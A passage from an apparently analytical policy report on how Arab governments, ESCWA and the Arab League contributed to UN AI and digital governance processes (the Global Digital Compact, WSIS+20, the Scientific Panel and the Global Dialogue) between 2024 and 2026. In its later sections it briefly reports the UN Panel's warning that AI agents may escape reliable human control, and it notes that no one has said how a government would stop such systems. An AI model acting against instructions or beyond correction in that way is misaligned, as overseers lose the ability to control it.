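However, governments had also used the Compact to call for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Switzerland pointed out that paragraph 5 of the Compact required new initiatives to build on existing mechanisms, so governments had tried to limit the overlap. Whether they succeeded depends on how the new mechanisms work.

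Almost everybody opposed duplication, but for different reasons. The EU wanted to protect existing discussions in Geneva and at the IGF, and the US opposed a new UN office for AI. Venezuela objected to new processes that not all states had agreed to, and ESCWA was defending its own role in WSIS. The wording on duplication could therefore have come from any of the four.

#### Financing, through successive drafts

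The demand on financing can be followed through the drafts of the WSIS+20 preamble, which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) posted online. In the 7 November 2025 draft (UN DESA, 2025), a paragraph welcoming contributions from governments and others came directly after one on the review's procedure. The order was the same in the 3 December draft.

UN DESA's text of 11 December included a new paragraph between them. It opened with the word "Welcoming" and referred to the UN's fourth financing conference and to the Sevilla Commitment, the agreement that governments reached there. UN DESA's next version, two days later, changed "Welcoming" to "Recalling", which is more neutral because a government can recall a text without approving of it. The adopted resolution, published by the UN General Assembly (2025), kept "Recalling" and changed "financing sustainable development"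 to "financing for development".

The reference to the financing conference entered this part of the preamble less than a week before adoption, and its wording then became less enthusiastic. The drafts do not show who proposed the reference or who wanted it weakened. ESCWA had helped Arab governments prepare for the conference, but the whole G77 had an interest in linking digital policy to development finance.

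In paragraph 67 of the resolution, governments invited ITU to set up an internal task force on financing mechanisms, which is to report to the CSTD in 2027, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. This reopens the financing question that ESCWA considered unfinished, but does not by itself provide the money that the speakers from Morocco and Libya had asked for.

The second revised draft of the Compact, dated 26 June 2024, recognised that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". In UN usage, "means of implementation" covers finance, technology and training. African states had asked for all three in February, before the Dubai consultations began.

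#### Internet governance

The Tunis Agenda set up the IGF, where governments and others discuss policy but do not make binding decisions. It also set up "enhanced cooperation", a process meant to let governments develop international internet policy on an equal footing. States have disagreed ever since about what enhanced cooperation requires.

*UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, reports that governments made the IGF permanent in 2025. This secures the first process but does not give governments the authority that Iraq claimed for them on behalf of the G77, because the IGF remains a place for discussion. The RCC nevertheless saw the outcome as supporting a multilateral (government-led) approach.

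Arab participants differed on this. Iraq's G77 statement reserved authority over internet policy for states. In Dubai, Sihem Trabelsi, who runs the Tunisian internet agency, had wanted other international institutions to adopt open consultations and include more groups. ESCWA did not choose between these views when it asked for the Tunis processes to be completed, so both sides could support its wording.

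#### Cultural, religious and ethical principles

The 2003 Geneva declaration already called for respect for cultural identity, traditions and religions, and a WSIS action line covers cultural diversity. Governments kept these commitments by keeping the WSIS framework. ESCWA wanted to go further, with a rule against imposing concepts that conflict with a society's principles. Such a rule could protect minority languages and local customs, but a government could also cite it to reject human rights standards.

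The Compact does not seem to have contained a general exemption of this kind. Iran declared that it was not bound by any parts that conflicted with its laws, Islamic culture or religious norms. It would have had less need to do so if the text had already allowed for them.

The idea also had support outside the Arab states. According to Digital Watch's AI-generated summary of the February 2024 talks, Bangladesh wanted the Compact to recognise each country's right to govern its digital domain in line with its cultural values. Even a clause close to ESCWA's wording could therefore have come from several sources.

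#### Technology transfer

The US accepted the Pact's language on technology transfer on the understanding that transfers would be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. The UK took the same position on the Compact. Under that reading, a company or government that owns a technology has no duty to share it. ESCWA had asked the UN only to "encourage" transfers, so the result is fairly close to its request. It falls further short of what Egypt wanted on intellectual property.

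China, Cabo Verde and the African Group had asked for technology transfer in February 2024. The African Group includes ten Arab League members, so a separate Arab contribution is even harder to identify.

#### Data privacy and sovereignty

Data governance, the subject that concerned Ben Amor in Dubai, is one of the Compact's five objectives. It is less clear whether the text includes sovereignty over data. Iran asserted that countries have jurisdiction over the data and digital infrastructure in their territories, and therefore rejected ten paragraphs or subparagraphs of the Compact. The US affirmed the importance of data protection but denied that international law required the measures in the text.

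ESCWA asked for "due consideration", which was much weaker than Iran's position, and the Compact may satisfy ESCWA's request. The African Group had also asked for respect for national rights over digital territory. The G77 was still seeking amendments on sovereignty in October 2025, so the Compact had not settled the issue for developing countries.

#### A role for the regional commissions

This demand would have been the best test of ESCWA's influence, because governments and blocs outside the region had less reason to make it. Governments gave the main coordinating work to bodies other than the regional commissions. The UN Group on the Information Society received the joint road map, ITU received the task force on financing, and the CSTD is to consider the results of both. According to the RCC, the General Assembly is to consider a report in 2027 on progress towards the Compact's goals.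 ESCWA can contribute to this work.

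## Arab input to the UN's work on AI governance

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that Guterres convened in October 2023, recorded no consultation by ESCWA. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), lists 47 consultation events from 2024, including 15 in Europe and two in the Middle East. The two Middle East events were the World Government Summit on 12 February and a meeting in Riyadh on 14 May, neither of which ESCWA organised. ESCWA's Dubai conference on 22 May fell within the period the list covers but is not on it.

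The December 2023 interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, has no list of consultations. ESCWA is missing from both the interim and final reports' lists of abbreviations. The final report's list also omits the other four regional commissions, so the Body does not seem to have overlooked the Arab region in particular.

ESCWA may still have contributed indirectly to the work of the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI. In slides about its work, the Body counted more than 250 written submissions. It also met a committee of UN agencies on 11 March 2024 and thanked UN staff for their advice without naming them. A separate paper on AI governance by the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2024) includes ESCWA in its list of abbreviations, but that alone does not show what ESCWA contributed.

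### Arab governments and the Advisory Body

In October 2020, before the Body existed, Saudi Arabia hosted a roundtable on whether the UN should create such a group, as part of its Global AI Summit in Riyadh. According to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia hosts key meeting to discuss establishment of UN advisory body* (2020), a UN official opened the session, and Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Singapore and Ethiopia took part. Guterres had announced before the roundtable that he intended to start discussions on an advisory body.

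The UN Secretary-General chose the members of his High-level Advisory Body on AI from more than 1,800 nominees. A UN list of 26 October 2023 includes Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist and member of the Saudi Shura Council, which advises the king. Mohamed Farahat, an Egyptian lawyer, was also a member.

Under the Body's terms of reference, members served in a personal capacity, but the Saudi government seems to have viewed Al-Abdulkarim's role differently. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in UN High-level AI Advisory Body Meeting* says that Al-Abdulkarim "represented" the Kingdom at the first in-person meeting and that a delegation from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) also took part. The meeting took place in New York on 7–8 December 2023, just before the interim report came out.

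The best-documented regional discussion with the Body was the Riyadh meeting of 14 May 2024. SDAIA organised it with the Body and ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational, scientific and cultural organisation. Experts from 53 countries discussed the interim report, according to a Saudi Press Agency story carried by Bawaba AI. The story mentions gaps in education and skills and a wish for policies that reflect the international community's needs, but lists no recommendations. Because participants came from more than twice as many countries as the League has members, the meeting could not have produced a specifically Arab position.

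Farahat is the only member with a documented link to ESCWA's consultations. He spoke on a panel about AI regulation and ethics at ESCWA's Amman forum in February 2025, five months after the Body finished its report.

### ESCWA's own AI discussions in 2024

ESCWA held three discussions on AI in 2024, but only the results of the one in Dubai are known to have gone to a UN body. The high-level dialogue at the Arab Forum for Sustainable Development dealt with policies and safeguards for AI and other new technologies. eTrade for all reported that participants also discussed the digital divide and poor cooperation between the groups involved. It did not report any recommendations or say that ESCWA sent the results to a UN body.

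In Dubai on 22 May, Ahmad Said of Egypt's communications ministry said AI could help countries reach the UN's development goals but could also displace workers and widen inequality between nations. He recommended training and institution-building, within countries and internationally. Sihem Trabelsi of Tunisia thought enhanced cooperation between governments could help against cyber threats, including those from AI.

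Two other speakers, Humaid Al-Basti of the UAE and Mohamed Ben Amor of the Arab ICT Organization, defended WSIS as a framework that could cover AI. Ben Amor expected AI to drive a "fifth industrial revolution" and thought WSIS should bring governments, companies, academics and civil society together. Neither explained how a framework built around access and development would deal with unsafe AI systems.

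UNCTAD wrote up these remarks for the CSTD. They are not known to have reached the Advisory Body, which had consulted the CSTD on 16 April, five weeks too early to hear about them. In its interim report, the Body had already asked how to finance AI training and institutions, so its later proposals for a training network and a global AI fund did not depend on the Dubai remarks.

The third discussion took place in Riyadh on 15 December 2024, two days before the consultation on the Compact at the same IGF. ESCWA's three-paragraph news item, *Artificial intelligence governance in the Arab region* (2024), reports that participants discussed challenges, good practice and existing initiatives, but it names no recommendations and no UN recipient. The Internet Governance Forum's programme, *AI Governance in the Arab Region* (2024), adds that experts were drafting an Arab AI strategy under the League.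 Ben Amor spoke again, and his organisation, AICTO, reported that he called for closer Arab cooperation and presented a plan for "digital leadership and sovereignty".

The Advisory Body had finished its work by then. But governments were about to negotiate the terms of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, so written recommendations from Riyadh would have been well timed.

### Negotiating the Panel and the Dialogue

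Those negotiations were under way by 17 January 2025, when Iraq spoke for the Group of 77. Iraq wanted the Dialogue to be inclusive but to keep "a strong intergovernmental foundation", with states' priorities at the centre of its outcomes, and it wanted that principle to guide the Dialogue's format, location and participation. It wanted the Panel to give governments the knowledge they needed to benefit from AI, and it asked for the use of AI to take account of the 2003 WSIS declaration. The reference to WSIS resembles the argument in Dubai, but Iraq was again speaking for the whole G77.

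According to Minkara (2026), the General Assembly set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Governments included the cultural and linguistic implications of AI among the Dialogue's subjects and gave themselves the power to appoint the Panel's members. But they opened the Dialogue to companies, academics and civil society, and its first meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs rather than a negotiated text.

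UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists Tuka Alhanai of the UAE and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt among the Panel's members. Their terms run from February 2026 to February 2029. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel*, the UAE government welcomed Alhanai's appointment as a sign of Emirati scientific talent and offered to support the Panel's first report. But the Panel's experts, like the Advisory Body's members, serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments.

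Arab officials were active in other AI forums in 2025. In February the Arab League held a two-day meeting in Cairo, and the League's *Arab Dialogue Circle on "Artificial Intelligence in the Arab World"* (2025) proposed laws to keep the use of AI in line with "authentic Arab values". In July Majed Al Mesmar of the UAE co-chaired ITU's AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarised the discussions.

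### The Cairo consultation, May 2026

ESCWA had a clearer role in preparing for the UN's Dialogue than with the Advisory Body. On 19 May 2026, ESCWA and the League held an expert meeting and open consultation on the Dialogue, hosted by Egypt's communications ministry. According to ESCWA's *The 2nd Interregional Dialogue on Digital Cooperation* (2026), the UN commissions for Africa and for Latin America and the Caribbean ran similar consultations that spring.

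The League's permanent Arab committee on AI and emerging technologies held its founding meetings in Cairo on 18 and 19 May. The committee reports to the Arab communications ministers and may eventually give Arab governments a way to approve a common position on AI, which ESCWA's consultations could not provide.

At ESCWA's meeting, Faten Al-Anzi of SDAIA presented Saudi Arabia's rules and institutions, including more than 300 data offices in government bodies and guidelines on deepfakes. Okaz reported that she stressed trust, inclusion and international cooperation. She mainly described national achievements and made no specific request to the UN.

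The Arab Federation for Digital Economy (2026) proposed a "Global Fund for Just Transition" to pay for retraining and temporary support. Makers of robots and AI could contribute, as could companies that replace workers on a large scale, but the federation left the financing details to international negotiation. Its assistant secretary-general, Ayman Ghoneim, warned of a cycle in which companies automate to cut costs, workers lose income and demand falls. He considered the danger greater in the Arab region because youth unemployment was already about 26%.

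ESCWA's note does not set out the meeting's conclusions. ESCWA scheduled a 45-minute session in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, at which an Egyptian official would present the main messages. ESCWA may have sent the messages to the organisers earlier, but it described the Geneva session as preparation for the Dialogue's next meeting, in New York in 2027.

### The Arab Group statement of June 2026

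The clearest Arab position on AI governance came from the diplomats in New York. On 19 June 2026 the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly, and Saudi Arabia replied for the Arab Group. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* records four demands:

1. States should have a "sovereign right" to set national AI policy according to their own priorities and conditions.
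2. Developing countries should have fair access to technology, infrastructure, computing resources and data.
3. Countries should receive help with skills, research and technology transfer.
4. Ethical frameworks should promote reliability, transparency and accountability, and respect privacy and human rights, while taking account of each state's culture and values.

The Group also wanted global governance to be based on consensus among member states. It accepted a continuing dialogue with companies, academics and civil society but insisted on a "crucial role" for states in any future arrangement.

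Saudi press accounts include a call for action on misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks that is not in the transcript. The call appears in Okaz and in Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, on Behalf of the Arab Group, Stresses Shared International Responsibility*, which took its text from the Saudi Press Agency. The ambassador may have skipped it to stay within the five-minute limit, or the interpreter or the transcription software may have missed it.

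Most of this resembles ESCWA's 2024 submission to the CSTD. But the Group was milder on culture, as it did not mention religion or repeat ESCWA's demand for a rule against imposing conflicting concepts. It went further on sovereignty, where ESCWA had asked only for due consideration of national data sovereignty. The Group did not mention the Tunis Agenda, duplication or the regional commissions.

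The G77, which had spoken a few minutes earlier, also asked for technology transfer and help with skills, but it did not mention cultural values or a sovereign right to set policy. The Arab Group added those two points at this meeting, although other developing countries had made similar points in earlier digital negotiations.

### Risks the statement left out

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. It warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities and that developing countries remained largely shut out of building and governing the technology, according to Arab News' *Global South excluded from AI governance, UN warns, as safeguards lag tech* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. The US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and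 China has about 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind.

The Panel's findings support the Arab Group's complaint about unequal access. The Panel went beyond access, however, and traced the divide to countries' unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. It also covered several dangers that the Group did not mention:

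| Risk | ESCWA's meetings, 2024–2026 | Arab Group, June 2026 | Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal access and skills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deepfakes | Yes | Press accounts only | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Press accounts only | Yes |
| Job losses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm to chatbot users' mental health | Not recorded | No | Yes |
| AI agents that people cannot reliably control | Not recorded | No | Yes |
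| Biological risks | Not recorded | No | Yes |

The most surprising omission is job losses, because speakers had raised them in Dubai in 2024 and again in Cairo a month before the statement. This suggests that the diplomats did not work directly from the Cairo discussion, or that they preferred to stress AI's benefits for development.

The Arab discussions as a whole have a bigger gap on loss of control over AI systems. At another ESCWA event in 2026, Ben Amor welcomed AI agents as a step towards more autonomous government systems, according to AICTO (2026). He listed cybersecurity, governance and digital sovereignty among the challenges. The published summary does not cover how a government would stop or correct such a system if it acted against instructions.

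The Group had only five minutes and spoke twelve days before the Panel's report came out, so it may have cared about risks it did not mention. But other speakers had already raised some of these risks that morning. The Assembly's president had mentioned reports of chatbots encouraging teenagers towards suicide, and Bengio had warned about excessive concentration of power. The EU, under the same time limit, asked the Panel for papers on jobs, children, the environment and malicious use by non-state actors.

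### The Geneva Dialogue, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. SDAIA held a session there with a Saudi-based AI ethics centre and the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body in Riyadh. At the session, the DCO launched a guidebook on ethical AI for policymakers.

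Tanner and colleagues reported that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank help with skills and institutions first. Most other groups put safety first. The Arab Group's emphasis in June was therefore typical of governments.

According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary identified four areas of emerging agreement. These included AI's cultural and linguistic effects and the gaps in computing power, data and skills, both of which were Arab concerns. The co-chairs also stressed human rights, the protection of children and the involvement of groups outside government. The four areas did not include a sovereign right to set AI policy or a requirement of consensus among states.

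Guterres instead called in Geneva for globally harmonised rules, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI is Developing Faster than Rules Can Keep Up* (2026). IISD (2026) listed his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Red lines, which are limits that nobody may cross, are hard to reconcile with a right for each state to set policy by its own priorities.

### Sovereignty and culture as conditions

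The first argument for making sovereignty a condition of AI governance is that governments have little reason to accept rules from a process that excluded them. The Advisory Body examined seven existing international AI initiatives, including the OECD's principles and the G7's Hiroshima process, and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. These included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, the two groups to which Arab states belong.

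Ressa told the Assembly that developing countries understand best what it means to rely on systems they "did not build, cannot inspect, and do not control". Pericas (2026) warned that parts of the Arab region could become locked into dependence on a few foreign suppliers. National authority over data and public purchasing would give governments some protection against this.

Culture also matters for practical reasons. People ask chatbots about religion, family law and history, and a system trained mostly on foreign material may give answers that are wrong or offensive in the user's country. Civil society groups accept part of this argument. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* on the Geneva meeting, they asked states to recognise that AI systems develop in particular social and historical contexts and can reinforce inequality.

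Their wider aim, however, was a governance framework based on human rights, which a cultural condition could weaken. The Arab Group named human rights and national values in the same sentence without saying which should prevail when they conflict. A government could cite societal values to justify censorship or the surveillance of dissidents, and outsiders would have no agreed way to test the claim. EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), from the same June meeting, called for AI that respects human rights and democratic principles, with no exception for culture.

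Sovereignty also offers little protection against harm that crosses borders. Someone in a country with weak rules can launch a cyberattack or spread a deepfake in a country with strict ones. Requiring consensus would let a single government delay a common response, even though the abilities of AI agents are doubling within months.

The right to set policy alone may be of little use to small states. Pericas noted that the Arab region has no harmonised framework for AI, and a small government negotiating on its own has little leverage over a large AI company. Arab states would have more leverage if they agreed on common rules, as ESCWA has urged them to do on digital law, but each would then have to give up some of the freedom to set its own policy that the Arab Group claimed for its members.

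National discretion is easiest to defend when a decision mainly affects a country's own people and leaves their rights intact, such as which language public services use or what AI tutors teach in schools. It is much harder to defend for surveillance, cyberattacks or biological risks, where an exception could endanger other countries or remove protection from the people who need it most. The Arab Group did not distinguish between these cases.
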